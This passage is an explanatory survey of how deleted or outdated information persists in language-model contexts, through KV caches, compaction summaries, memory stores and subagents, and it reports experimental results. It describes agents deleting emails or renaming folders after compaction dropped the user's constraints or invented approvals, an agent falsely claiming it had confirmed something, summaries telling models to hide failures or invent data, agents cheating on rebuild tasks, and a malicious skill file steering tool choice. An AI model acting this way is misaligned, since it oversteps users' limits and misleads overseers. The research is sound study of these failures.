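The four-token example shows how this could work. Suppose, as in an earlier variant, that the value of "Monday" is (0.2, 1) because it includes some information about Thursday. Deleting "Thursday" would leave a Thursday part of 0.17 in the output. A replacement entry could instead keep the old key of "Thursday" but have the value (−0.54, 0.84). With weights of 0.24 for this entry and 0.64 for "Monday", the two Thursday parts cancel, and the output is (0, 0.84), the same as if nobody had mentioned Thursday.

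But the cancellation depends on the weights, and therefore on the query. With the query (2, 0, −1, 3) from the section on instructions, the replacement gets a weight of 0.04 and "Monday" gets 0.81, which leaves a Thursday part of 0.14. One entry can't cancel the contamination for every query, so such a method has to learn replacements that work well for likely queries.

To produce the replacements, Li and colleagues run the model over the passage with a small set of extra weights switched on, numbering about 0.6% of the model's own. They trained these weights so that the model, starting from the edited cache, would write what it would have written without the passage. They trained first on 80,000 examples made from Wikipedia, then on about 11,500 examples of the tasks described below. The extra weights process only the prefix and the passage, not the question, so one edit can serve any number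 of later questions.

### Two numbers under one key

The main test resembles the meeting example. Li and colleagues hid two sentences in unrelated essays, each giving a "special magic number" for the same random key. After the model had processed the whole text, they erased the earlier sentence and asked for any numbers given for that key. The correct answer was only the later number. Contexts ranged from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens.

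These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The times exclude the first processing of the text, which all the methods share:

| Method | Right at 1K | Right at 8K | Right at 32K | Total seconds at 1K | Total seconds at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the whole suffix | 100% | 100% | 100% | 21 | 664 |
| KVEraser | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18 | 32 |
| Instruction to ignore the sentence | 5% | 14% | 51% | 26 | 33 |
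| Recompute the first 15% of the suffix | 22% | 31% | 29% | 36 | 153 |
| Recompute the last 15% of the suffix | 26% | 21% | 27% | 38 | 221 |
| Delete and shift | 0% | 0% | 3% | 38 | 80 |

KVEraser also got nearly every answer right with Qwen3-8B, the model used in the main experiments. From 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, KVEraser's running time rose by 29.6%, while that of full recomputation increased by a factor of 17.6.

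The low scores of the other methods have different causes. With Qwen3-8B, the instruction worked best of the simpler methods in short contexts, but as the context grew, the model increasingly gave both numbers, which shows that the erased sentence still influenced the answer. With Llama, the instruction worked better in long contexts than in short ones, so the results don't support a general rule about length.

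After deletion and shifting, or after partial recomputation, the model often gave the right number along with others that were in neither sentence, and the scoring counted these answers as wrong. The scores are good evidence that a cache with mismatched parts works badly, but they are weak evidence about whether the erased number survived in it.

### Misleading passages and malicious files

Two further tests used more realistic text. For the first, Li and colleagues took questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly from long documents and inserted a Wikipedia passage of 100 tokens that made it answer wrongly. For the second, they inserted a malicious "skill file", a set of instructions for an AI agent, which made the model choose the wrong software tool. Without any erasure, then, the model would have failed every case. The numbers of errors that remained were:

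| Method | Wrong answers to 822 questions | Wrong tools in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| KVEraser | 94 | 14 |
| Recompute the first 15% of the suffix | 165 | 58 |
| Recompute the last 15% of the suffix | 325 | 45 |
| Delete and shift | 329 | 72 |
| Instruction to ignore the passage | 625 | 38 |

Recomputing the whole suffix did best on both tasks. It took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long as KVEraser on the question task and 10.7 times as long on the tool task.

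The instruction to ignore the earlier text ranked last on the questions but second on the tools, perhaps partly because of its wording. For the questions, it repeated the whole misleading passage just before the question, while for the tools it referred to the skill file without repeating its contents. It is safer to ask a model to ignore something without quoting it.

KVEraser doesn't always cancel the passage's influence. Nearly half of its 94 wrong answers relied on the misleading text, and in all 14 tool errors the model chose the tool named in the malicious file. An attack that still works 14 times in 100 is a serious security problem, so full recomputation would be worth the wait in that case. For a stale fact in a long document, the faster method may be good enough.

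Li and colleagues state that KVEraser aims for functional erasure, because "the reused suffix states still reflect the erased span". They also assume that someone has already found the passage to erase, and they tested only one continuous passage at a time. Passage length was a smaller limitation, since an earlier version trained on passages of up to 100 tokens answered 80.4% of questions correctly after erasing 100 tokens and 77.8% after erasing 1,000.

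### What later states retain

Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, provide the most direct evidence of how much of a deleted passage the remaining states can contain. They trained reasoning models to divide their work into blocks and write a short summary after each. The software then deletes the block's cache entries but keeps the summary's, which the model computed while it could still attend to the full block. The aim is to save memory, so surviving information is an advantage here.

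The researchers tested a version of Qwen3-8B, trained in this way, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a maths competition. It got 66.1% right under the normal procedure. When the software instead discarded the cache after each summary and recomputed it from the problem and the summaries alone, accuracy fell to 50.8%. The wording of each summary stayed the same, but its new states contained nothing from the deleted reasoning beyond those words.

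This is strong evidence that the original states mattered, but lost information may not explain the whole drop. The model had learned to use summary states computed while the reasoning was still in context, so the recomputed states were also unfamiliar input. The second figure is less precise than the first because it comes from eight attempts at each problem instead of 64.

In a separate experiment that tested for information directly, Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of real reasoning texts and left the summaries unchanged. They then trained a small network to identify each digit from the keys and values of a summary, and measured its accuracy on passcodes that were not in the training data. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

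| Summary | Could it attend to the passcode? | Digits right, Qwen3-8B | Digits right, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | no, it came before the passcode | 10% | 10% |
| Second | yes | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third | no, the block was already gone | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The third summary could get information about the passcode only through the cached states of the second, whose text was unrelated to the passcode. In Qwen3-8B, the network did little better than chance on the third summary's fourth layer (10.8%) but reached 26.5% on the last. This would be expected if information needs several layers to pass from the block to one summary and then to the next. If its successes on the five digits were independent, the network would get the whole passcode right about once in 740 attempts, compared with once in 100,000 by guessing.

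Kontonis and colleagues found the same pattern in a tiny four-layer transformer. The signal weakened with distance but was still about 1.3 times chance seven blocks after the digits. It stayed roughly constant during training while the model got much better at its task. The leak therefore seems to be a side effect of attention, since the model was evidently not learning to pass these digits on.

A trained network may detect a passcode that the model itself would not use or repeat. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ABRIDGEKV*, tested the model's own recall. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to compress every 512 tokens of its reasoning into a smaller set of learned cache entries, and the software then deleted the original entries. They planted a statement such as "$Q_7 = 7391$" in one block and later prompted the model for the value. It reproduced all four digits in 73% of cases,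 compared with 98% for a model with its full cache, and did as well after eight compressions as after one.

When Cai and colleagues also removed the learned entries for that block, recall fell to zero. The rest of the cache may still have held traces of the number, but not enough for the model to repeat it. Such traces probably won't make a model give the wrong meeting day, but a company that has promised to delete a customer's passcode can't assume that removing the passcode's cache entries deletes every trace of it.

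### What full recomputation leaves behind

Recomputing the suffix gives exactly the right states for the edited transcript, but it doesn't change the remaining text. That text still includes the promise of an agenda on Wednesday evening, which would not have been written if nobody had mentioned Thursday.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* therefore extends deletion to dependent messages. If the model had message $m$ in its context when it wrote a reply, that reply depends on $m$. So does any reply that the model wrote with a dependent reply in its context. The full set to delete is

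$$\mathrm{Dep}(m)=\{m\}\cup\bigcup_{m'}\mathrm{Dep}(m')$$

where $m'$ runs over all replies that had $m$ in their context. A program can find this set if it records, for every reply, which messages the model received.

In one version of the paper's Paris example, the model had message 1 in its context when it wrote replies 2, 4 and 8, but not when it wrote reply 6. Deleting message 1 therefore means deleting 2, 4 and 8 as well. Messages 3, 5, 6 and 7 can stay.

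This rule is strict because it can count a reply as dependent on a message that left no trace in it. In an ordinary chat, every reply has all earlier messages in its context, so deleting the first message would also delete all the model's replies. The paper's system, DeLLM, avoids this by giving the model at most the five earlier messages most similar to each new one. This selection lowered accuracy on questions about long conversations between people. GPT-4.1 nano got 79% right with DeLLM and 84% with the whole conversation, and GPT-5 nano got 69% and 76%.

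The selection also helps with erasure. If DeLLM didn't give the model message 1 or anything that depends on it, the model received the same context as if message 1 had never existed. The replies that remain after a deletion therefore don't need to be rewritten, as long as the user would have sent the same messages.

The main deletion test used 100 invented people with ten facts each. The user told the model the facts, asked it to forget one, and then asked about that fact and three others.

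| System | Right about the deleted fact | Right about the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano with the full history | 96% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano with DeLLM | 2.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5 nano with the full history | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5 nano with DeLLM | 2.5% | 100% |

With no history, the models got 1% and 1.7% of the deleted facts right, so DeLLM came very close to the best possible result. Deleting messages by their similarity to the request worked much worse. For 20 of the people, matching DeLLM this way meant deleting so many messages that accuracy on the other facts fell to about 26%.

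The test was easy in one respect, because each fact had its own message and the request clearly identified which one to delete. DeLLM also doesn't track how the user's messages depend on one another. A user who deletes "I live in Paris" may have written elsewhere "I usually run next to river Seine", and that message stays unless it also matches the request.

Ordinary products offer less. The same paper reports that Gemini lets users delete single prompts, but information from a deleted prompt still appeared in later replies. Microsoft's Copilot mentioned a fact again after the user had removed it from the saved memories and asked the model to forget it, because the fact was still in the chat history.

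### What providers' editing tools remove

Developers who build on Claude can have parts of a conversation removed automatically. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the service can clear old tool results, such as file contents or web search findings, and the model's reasoning from earlier turns. By default, it starts clearing tool results when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, removes the oldest first, and keeps the three most recent.

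The service makes these changes before the text reaches the model, and clearing invalidates the stored cache from that point on. The model therefore has to recompute the suffix, and its states no longer reflect the cleared material. The service leaves the model's later replies unchanged, though. If an old calendar search gave the meeting day as Thursday and the model then promised an agenda on Wednesday, clearing the search result doesn't remove that promise.

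Even the states differ from those of a conversation without the search. The service puts a short notice where each result was, indicating that something is missing. It also keeps the model's request to the tool unless the developer chooses otherwise, and that request may contain the outdated information. If the developer has switched on memory files, Claude gets a warning before clearing starts and can save important findings, which may include the wrong day.

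Anthropic designed this feature to save space and keep the model focused, so its rules clear content by age and type. The developer can exempt particular tools, but no setting removes one particular false statement. The developer's program also keeps the full history, so the cleared text will return if a later request omits the setting.

A developer can instead remove a single sentence by editing the history before sending it. On recent Claude models, however, changing an earlier turn can invalidate the stored reasoning in every later reply.

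It is harder to check what remains after OpenAI's automatic compaction. When a conversation passes a set length, the service prunes the context and carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in an encrypted item. A developer can't inspect this item for "Thursday", so they can only find out whether the old day still has an effect by testing the model's answers.

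## Summaries that replace the context

Most coding agents compact a conversation into a plain-text summary that anyone can read, unlike OpenAI's encrypted item. This short summary replaces the old conversation, but that may not get rid of "Thursday". The model that writes the summary has read the old conversation, and the words it chooses determine what carries over.

### How compaction works

The program that runs an agent, often called a harness, sends the context to the model, carries out the model's tool calls and adds the results. It also keeps track of the length. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the usual trigger as

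$$\ell(H)\ge\alpha L_{\max}$$

where $\ell(H)$ is the length of the history in tokens, $L_{\max}$ is the model's limit, and $\alpha$ is a fraction that the harness sets. This fraction is usually 90–95%, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. With a limit of 200,000 tokens and $\alpha=0.95$, compaction starts at 190,000. A model can also learn to choose the moment itself, which improved results on two coding benchmarks in *AutoCompact* (2026).

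A typical compaction has four steps:

1. The harness adds a request for a summary after the last message.
2. A model writes the summary. This is usually the same model that has been doing the work.
3. The harness builds a new context from the developer's standing instructions, the summary and, in many products, the latest messages word for word.
4. The model reads this context and carries on. The next compaction covers the summary and everything added since.

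A cheaper model can write the summary, but the results vary. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries in experiments by Salle and colleagues, GPT-5.4's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's score showed no clear change.

A harness could avoid building on old summaries by summarising the full history again for every request. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) estimate that summarising a history of 800,000 tokens into 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes each time. Most products therefore keep the full history in storage but work from the latest summary.

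### What can pass through a summary

If the harness keeps only the text of the summary, direct reading ends because "Thursday" is no longer in the context unless the summary repeats it. Relay through cached states ends too, because the model computes the summary's states afresh. (The designs that keep a summary's original cached states leave that route open.) What remains is relay through written text. Here are three possible summaries of the conversation about the meeting:

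- "The user has moved the meeting from Thursday to Monday."
- "The meeting is on Monday. The agenda will be ready on Wednesday evening."
- "The meeting is on Thursday."

The first summary keeps the old day but marks it as outdated. The second omits "Thursday" but keeps the promise that depended on it. The third has lost the correction. Compaction achieves exact erasure only if the new context is word for word what it would have been if nobody had mentioned Thursday.

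A summary's length limits how much information it can hold. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000\approx 16.6$ bits, so 200 tokens carry at most about 3,300 bits. That would be enough for 250 random four-digit codes if any sequence of tokens could serve as a summary, but ordinary sentences hold far less. By the same measure, a context of 100,000 tokens can hold 500 times as much, so a 200-token summary of it has to omit most of the exact detail. Specific numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions are lost first, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026).

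A short summary can't carry over thousands of old values, but it can still include a single wrong conclusion, since recording whether a meeting is on Thursday or Monday takes only one bit.

Tirmazi and colleagues generalise this limit. They treat compaction as a game in which one player turns the context into a short message before knowing the question, and another player answers from that message alone. They compare this game to one-way communication, a known problem in computer science in which Alice has some data, Bob has a question about it, and Alice may send Bob one message. They prove that the shortest message that achieves a given error rate is exactly the same length in both. The proof is short because the summariser has the same task as Alice, and the model that reads the summary has the same task as Bob. Existing lower bounds on the length of Alice's message therefore apply to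 every summary, however capable its reader is.

For example, suppose an agent has found that a project uses 1,000 software packages out of 2 million that exist. If it must later be able to tell whether any given package is among them, without ever being wrong, its summary has to determine the whole set. For $N$ packages out of $U$, that takes at least

$$N\log_2\frac{U}{N}=1000\times\log_2 2000\approx 10{,}966\text{ bits}$$

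or more than 660 tokens. No prompt or model can fit it into 200.

The theory also compares free-form summaries with methods that only select pieces of the original. A free-form summary needs 1,024 bits to record which of 1,024 known items are present, one bit per item. A method that can only copy items, each 10 bits long, needs room for 10,240 bits.

A real summariser can fall far short of what the theory allows. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that all later questions would ask whether something was on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for such questions, did much better. Nobody would normally use a written summary for this, so the test is weak evidence about everyday tasks. The theory covers only one compaction, although later ones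 can't recover what the first one lost.

### Guesses that become facts

A summary can go wrong by adding something or by leaving something out. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that planned a change to one place, but the summary changed this into an instruction to remove calls to a function everywhere. The agent then made changes the user had not requested. No one could detect the error from the agent's later behaviour, because every later step followed from the summary.

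Compaction prompts encourage additions of this kind. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 such prompts from agent systems and found that 21 ask for decisions or next steps, so the summarizer has to interpret the task as well as record it. They also checked whether 26,881 summary entries from a widely used compactor had a source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. Only 3.4% of exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, had no source, compared with 67.7% of open to-do items and 86.1% of entries about what the user still wanted.

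In one task, the user wanted to send a friend, Leslie, a list of film titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became a plan to send Leslie "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found, including those Leslie had not asked for. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary. Of these 29 entries, 22 had no source, 3 contradicted a tool output and 4 had a source.

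These counts don't prove that the entries caused the failures, because successful runs follow their summaries too. Min and Chen found that 90.6% of entries without a source were correct, compared with 92.2% of those with one. In another of their examples, all three runs had the same misleading entry and one still succeeded.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, followed a single false belief in detail. A user had asked an agent, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8, to fix text that picked up stray line breaks when copied from a terminal program with the mouse. The agent worked out that it could intercept the program's copy function and decided in its reasoning to do so. Its context was compacted before it had written any code. Afterwards it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the copy function could not be intercepted.

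Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before that compaction and changed only the method. They also repeated part of the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

| What replaced the history | Qwen runs that kept the plan | GPT-6.1 Terra runs that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no compaction) | 15 of 15 | not tested |
| Verbatim record of all messages, with a tool for recovering the rest | 24 of 35 | not tested |
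| The same, but the tool can't recover reasoning | 40 of 70 | 14 of 20 |
| Shortened extracts | 12 of 35 | not tested |
| Summary written by the model | 13 of 35 | 0 of 20 |

The summariser didn't receive the agent's reasoning, which contained the decision. 26 of the 35 Qwen summaries stated as fact that interception was impossible, instead of leaving the question open. Some agents then treated this as their own finding. One wrote, "I confirmed earlier there's no public API", although it had not confirmed this.

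Whether these sentences caused the failures is less clear. In the Qwen runs, the summary's verdict had no clear link with the outcome, and several agents succeeded despite a strongly negative verdict. Agents without compaction had similar doubts, but they still had the reasoning that had resolved them. Losing that reasoning may matter more than the false sentence. Woolford also designed the verbatim method that did best, and the study covers only one case, though its main tests and scoring definition were fixed in advance.

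### Do existing errors survive?

Inventing a false belief is different from carrying over one that was already in the context. Carry-over could be tested directly by comparing summaries of the same context with and without a false statement, but such tests are scarce.

The closest evidence is from Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, which mainly tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, on invented office and coding tasks. Chu could check each summary against a separate record of what the agent was allowed to do. Chu then restarted the agent from the same point with the original summary, and again with neutral filler in place of the false sentences.

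In one task, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder, then later withdrew his approval. The summary recorded the approval, with an added condition, but left out the withdrawal. The agent renamed the folder in two of four runs, and in none when filler replaced the summary's sentence about the approval. Of 42 summaries with false approvals, 18 involved an approval that had been given and then withdrawn.

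False approvals were rare in summaries. In one set of new tasks, Chu found them in 0.1% of Qwen's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss's, though the true rates may be higher because only summaries flagged by a program were checked. Replacing the false sentences cut the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120, and the agent took no such actions when it had its full history. Chu combined two sets of runs for this comparison after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 out of 48.

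False restrictions were harder to undo. With the original summaries, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs. Replacing the false sentences only reduced this to 119, which could easily be chance, while rewriting them to state the true permission reduced it to 43. Many of these agents had earlier asked about the wrong target, such as the wrong document, and removing the false sentences didn't supply the right one.

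Summaries can contain worse things than a stale approval. Chu cites an OpenAI report that found instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in some summaries that models wrote during reinforcement learning. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's.

Unsupported entries don't usually last long in the same form. Min and Chen found that only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-do items in one summary were still there in the next, and 5.3% three summaries later. But the compactor kept adding new ones, about four per summary. Changes in manner may be more stable, since compaction did not reset those that Ding, Yu and colleagues measured.

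### Constraints that disappear

Wang and colleagues studied the opposite failure, in which a summary omits something that should stay. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but added "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of them.

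The constraint survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the user restated the constraint after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. One reason may be that a summary can also change the task. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the summary turned a request to suggest deletions into a plan to carry them out.

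For a larger test, they inserted 15 different constraints into contexts of about 100,000 tokens and checked whether each one appeared in the summary. On average, only 17% did. They compared three prompts:

| Prompt | Form of the summary | What it asks for about constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default | free text | nothing specific, only whatever would be helpful |
| Pi's, also used by the agent program OpenClaw | seven fixed sections | a section for constraints and preferences |
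| Anthropic's with an added instruction | free text | every lasting constraint, stated explicitly |

With gpt-oss-120b as the summariser and conversations full of tool calls, summaries retained 18.5% of the constraints under Anthropic's prompt and 36.3% under Pi's. Pi's advantage averaged 14.5 percentage points across the tool-use and research conversations, but Anthropic's prompt did slightly better in ordinary chats. The added instruction helped there, but the summaries still retained less than 40% of the constraints. The inbox experiment had used Pi's prompt, which has a fixed section for constraints, so including such a section does not guarantee that the model fills it in.

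In tool-use conversations, the compactors kept up to about 90% of the constraints when contexts were 10,000 tokens long, but this share fell substantially as contexts grew. The summaries stayed about the same length, so longer contexts left less room for each constraint. Constraints usually survived more often if they came near the end of a context or were introduced with "This is an important constraint".

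These contexts were partly artificial. The chat contexts joined an average of 128 separate conversations, so it could be reasonable to treat a rule from the first as no longer applying in the last. But each research context was a single task, and the summaries of those also lost most of the constraints. In another test, with 126 constraints that people wrote in real software issues, no compactor kept more than 28.6%.

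Salle and colleagues found a much higher survival rate in real coding sessions. They took 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and used one model to extract the constraints and another to check whether the next summary kept them. Of 269 constraints, 81% survived. What the user had asked for made a large difference:

| Kind of constraint | Share lost |
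|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What the agent should leave alone | 36.8% |

The gap between 17% and 81% has several likely causes. More than a third of the constraints in the real sessions described what to build, which a summariser needs in order to continue the task. Wang and colleagues chose constraints that could disappear without changing the task, and mostly tested smaller models. The 81% is also imprecise, because using a different model as the judge gave a survival rate of 75.5%.

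Summaries tend to omit more instructions after repeated compactions. Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild a program from its behaviour, with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. If every rule had the same chance of being lost at each compaction, the tenth summary would have omitted about 2.9. Some models evidently keep rules much better than others. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Only long runs reach a thirtieth compaction, so part of the rise may come from a changing mix of models.

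Hardly any of this showed in the agents' scores. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, starting compaction anywhere between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens made no clear difference to performance. An agent could reread the program files from disk, but the rules existed only in the context. However, the agents that cheated had started before their first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they began.

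### Making summaries safer

Since summarisers often omit constraints, a harness can store them separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy out any lasting constraints and add the list to each summary. This kept 90–95% of the constraints, and the share of test questions answered in line with them rose from about 54% to 93–96%. The list must also be updated when constraints change. Otherwise, it will contain both "don't delete anything" and the later permission to delete.

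To remove invented entries, Min and Chen had a separate model score each entry on whether it had a source, and deleted those that seemed to have none. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved in all three attempts rose from 64.3% to 73.2%. The gains in three other settings were between 2.1 and 7.1 percentage points. But an entry with a source can still be wrong. If the agent had looked up the meeting in an outdated calendar, "The meeting is on Thursday" would have a source and stay in the summary.

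A clearer prompt can prevent some errors. Chu's original standing instructions included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with one that limited approval to cases named in the rules or the user's request cut the share of summaries with false restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. Agents still asked for necessary approvals about as often as before. The new sentence was true in every task, but it could do harm where some requirements are unwritten.

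Another approach is to tell the agent how far to trust its summary. Min and Chen report that the agent program Hermes introduces each summary with a notice to treat it as background, not as instructions. Woolford and Suzuki's verbatim record came with similar advice to distinguish earlier claims from evidence. When they removed the advice, the number of runs that kept the plan fell from 24 to 20 of 35, which could be chance. The agents' use of the recovery tool changed more clearly. With the advice, 8 of 37 lookups concerned the design or earlier decisions, and 6 of those returned the original plan. Without it, none of 37 lookups did.

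Keeping the original retrievable therefore helps only if the agent realises something is missing. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and gave its location in the summary, but this did not improve any model's score. An agent may have no reason to search for a rule it has lost or to check a false statement in its summary.

A harness can also discard the previous compacted text and work from the original content at every pass, as *CliffCompaction* does (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026). An error that the summariser introduced last time then can't pass directly into the next summary, but a mistake in the original still can, because the summariser reads it again each time. To remove "Thursday" with this method, someone has to delete both it and the promise of an agenda on Wednesday from the saved history.

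## New conversations and separate model calls

A user can also start a new conversation instead of editing the old history. For example, they might open one and write "The meeting is on Monday. When should I send the agenda?" This is a context reset, which means starting again with a context that doesn't include the earlier exchange.

### Why a reset erases exactly

The next-token probabilities depend on the weights and the text in the context window, and an ordinary conversation changes only the text. If the new text is the same as it would have been had nobody mentioned Thursday, every hidden state, key and value is also the same, apart from rounding. The new text contains no "Thursday" to attend to and no promise of an agenda on Wednesday, and the model uses no cached state computed from text that included "Thursday". A cache that the provider has kept can't reintroduce "Thursday", because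 it can be used only for requests that begin with the old text.

Song (2026) points out in *Cross-Context Review* that a new session has no memory of the last one, whether it starts a second or a year later, so a reset is unlike a person returning to a problem after a rest.

All this assumes that nothing else puts the passage back. Xie and colleagues write an agent's reply as

$$a_t=\pi_\theta\big(u_t,\;W_t,\;R(M_t,u_t)\big)$$

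where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $u_t$ is the user's message, $W_t$ is the recent conversation, and $R(M_t,u_t)$ is whatever the program retrieves from a memory store $M_t$. Opening a new conversation empties $W_t$ and leaves the rest alone.

### What can bring "Thursday" back

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Memory feature | The app adds a note it saved from the old chat. |
| Files | The agent's notes file still contains "agenda for Thursday". |
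| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions list the old day. |
| Pasted text | The user copies in a draft from the old chat. |
| The next question | The user asks, "Can you finish the agenda by Wednesday evening?" |
| Weights | The provider trains a later model on the old chat. |

In consumer apps, earlier text is most likely to reach a new conversation through memory. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources, depending on the plan and region. A saved memory is stored separately from the chat, so deleting the chat doesn't necessarily delete the memory, and deleting the memory leaves the chat. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT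 less likely to bring the information up.

Even a temporary chat can use existing memories unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before the first message, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. OpenAI may still use limited context from earlier conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations. Stateless developer interfaces come closer to a clean start because the developer decides what each request contains.

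No setting stops a user who has read "Wednesday evening" from repeating it in the new chat, where the model receives it as a new fact. OpenAI may also train on personal chats if the user has left that setting on. One sentence about one meeting would probably leave no usable trace in the weights, but exact erasure is guaranteed only while the weights stay the same.

### Asking a memory store to forget

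The memory systems that Xie and colleagues tested failed nearly every request to forget, but the standard was strict, because one wrong answer about an unrelated fact was enough to fail a request. Separate scores explain more. These are for systems running on GPT-5.6 Luna, where an answer counts only if the system also passed the matching question in the control dialogue:

| System | What happens to a request to forget | Deleted facts handled correctly | Unrelated facts still available |
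|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | It goes into the store like any other message | 14.7% | 67.3% |
| Mem0 | The system could update its facts but seldom does | 8.5% | 80.0% |
| SimpleMem | It affects only the notes on that stretch of dialogue | 16.1% | 82.7% |
| A-MEM | It sometimes leads to a rewrite of a related note | 33.0% | 59.3% |
| LangMem | It leads to deletions, including of facts nobody named | 37.9% | 20.0% |
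| Whole history in the context, no store | The model has to ignore the fact | 26.8% | 73.3% |

Most of these systems never change the stored copy. Some also keep the same information in several forms, such as the original message, an extracted fact and a compressed note, so deleting one leaves the others.

These systems are best at handling requests to replace one value with another, such as moving a meeting from Thursday to Monday. On the two stronger models, every system handled at least 61.9% of replacements correctly when asked for the current value. But the old value was still in the store word for word, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of the attempts to extract it. The test used synthetic dialogues and covered requests in ordinary language. Finding and deleting each stored copy by hand doesn't depend on how the system interprets a request.

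### A helper with its own context

A program can also reset the context for one part of a task. Anthropic's documentation describes subagents, which start without the main agent's conversation in their context. The main agent writes a prompt for the subagent, and only the subagent's final message returns to the main agent. A "fork" is the exception, because it copies the whole conversation so far, including any errors in it.

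Suppose the main agent has read the correction. To confirm the booking, it sends a helper this message: "Check that the Thursday meeting is booked."

1. The helper's context now contains "Thursday" and no "Monday". In the four-token table from the first section, removing "Monday" raises the attention weight of "Thursday" from 0.24 to 0.67.
2. The helper searches the calendar for Thursday and finds nothing, because the meeting is on Monday. If it has permission, it may book a room for Thursday.
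3. It reports, "The Thursday meeting is now booked." This sentence enters the main agent's context after the correction and looks like independent confirmation.

The helper had only the mistake in its context, while the main agent also had the correction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scans a helper's final message for text that imitates system tags or the start of a new turn, but it doesn't remove or reword anything, so a wrong day in that message still reaches the main agent.

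"Check that the Monday meeting is booked" would have worked here, but it would fail in the same way if the main agent had the day wrong. An open question is safer: "On which day is the budget meeting in the calendar, and does it have a room?" This doesn't name a day for the helper to copy, and the answer can reveal a mistake.

There is a limit on how much of the passage's influence can reach the helper. Let $P(m)$ be the probability that the main agent writes message $m$, and $P'(m)$ the probability without the passage in its context. If the passage can reach the helper only through this message, then for any outcome $E$ in the helper's reply,

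$$|p(E)-p'(E)|\;\le\;\tfrac12\sum_m|P(m)-P'(m)|$$

If the passage shifts 3% of the probability from some messages to others, it can change the chance of the helper booking Thursday by at most 3 percentage points. But if the main agent writes "Thursday" every time because of the passage, and would never have written it otherwise, the limit is 100 points and the isolation guarantees nothing. The passage can also influence the helper through shared files and tools, which the formula leaves out.

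Messages can also contain too little. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, agents that managed others acted as if their helpers shared their state. The helpers did not by default pass on findings that other agents needed. Cognition had to work on each problem separately.

### One call that filters for another

A model call can also leave out unwanted material when it writes the message for the next call. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) uses one call to rewrite a prompt without opinions or irrelevant material, and a second to answer from the rewrite. In one example, the user asked which American actor plays in the band Dogstar and hesitantly suggested Johnny Depp. Given the original prompt, Llama 2 70B agreed with the user. After the first call removed the guess, the model correctly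 named Keanu Reeves.

| What the model read before answering | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The question with the user's opinion | 62.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7% |
| The rewrite together with the original | 74.5% |
| The rewrite alone | 80.3% |
| The question without any opinion | 82.0% |

The last row is the counterfactual case, and the rewrite came within two points of it. When the model saw the original alongside the cleaned version, the gain shrank by about a third. Filtering is a disadvantage when the user is right, because the filtered model loses the benefit that the plain model got from correct suggestions. The questions were short and the model is old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to a long session today.

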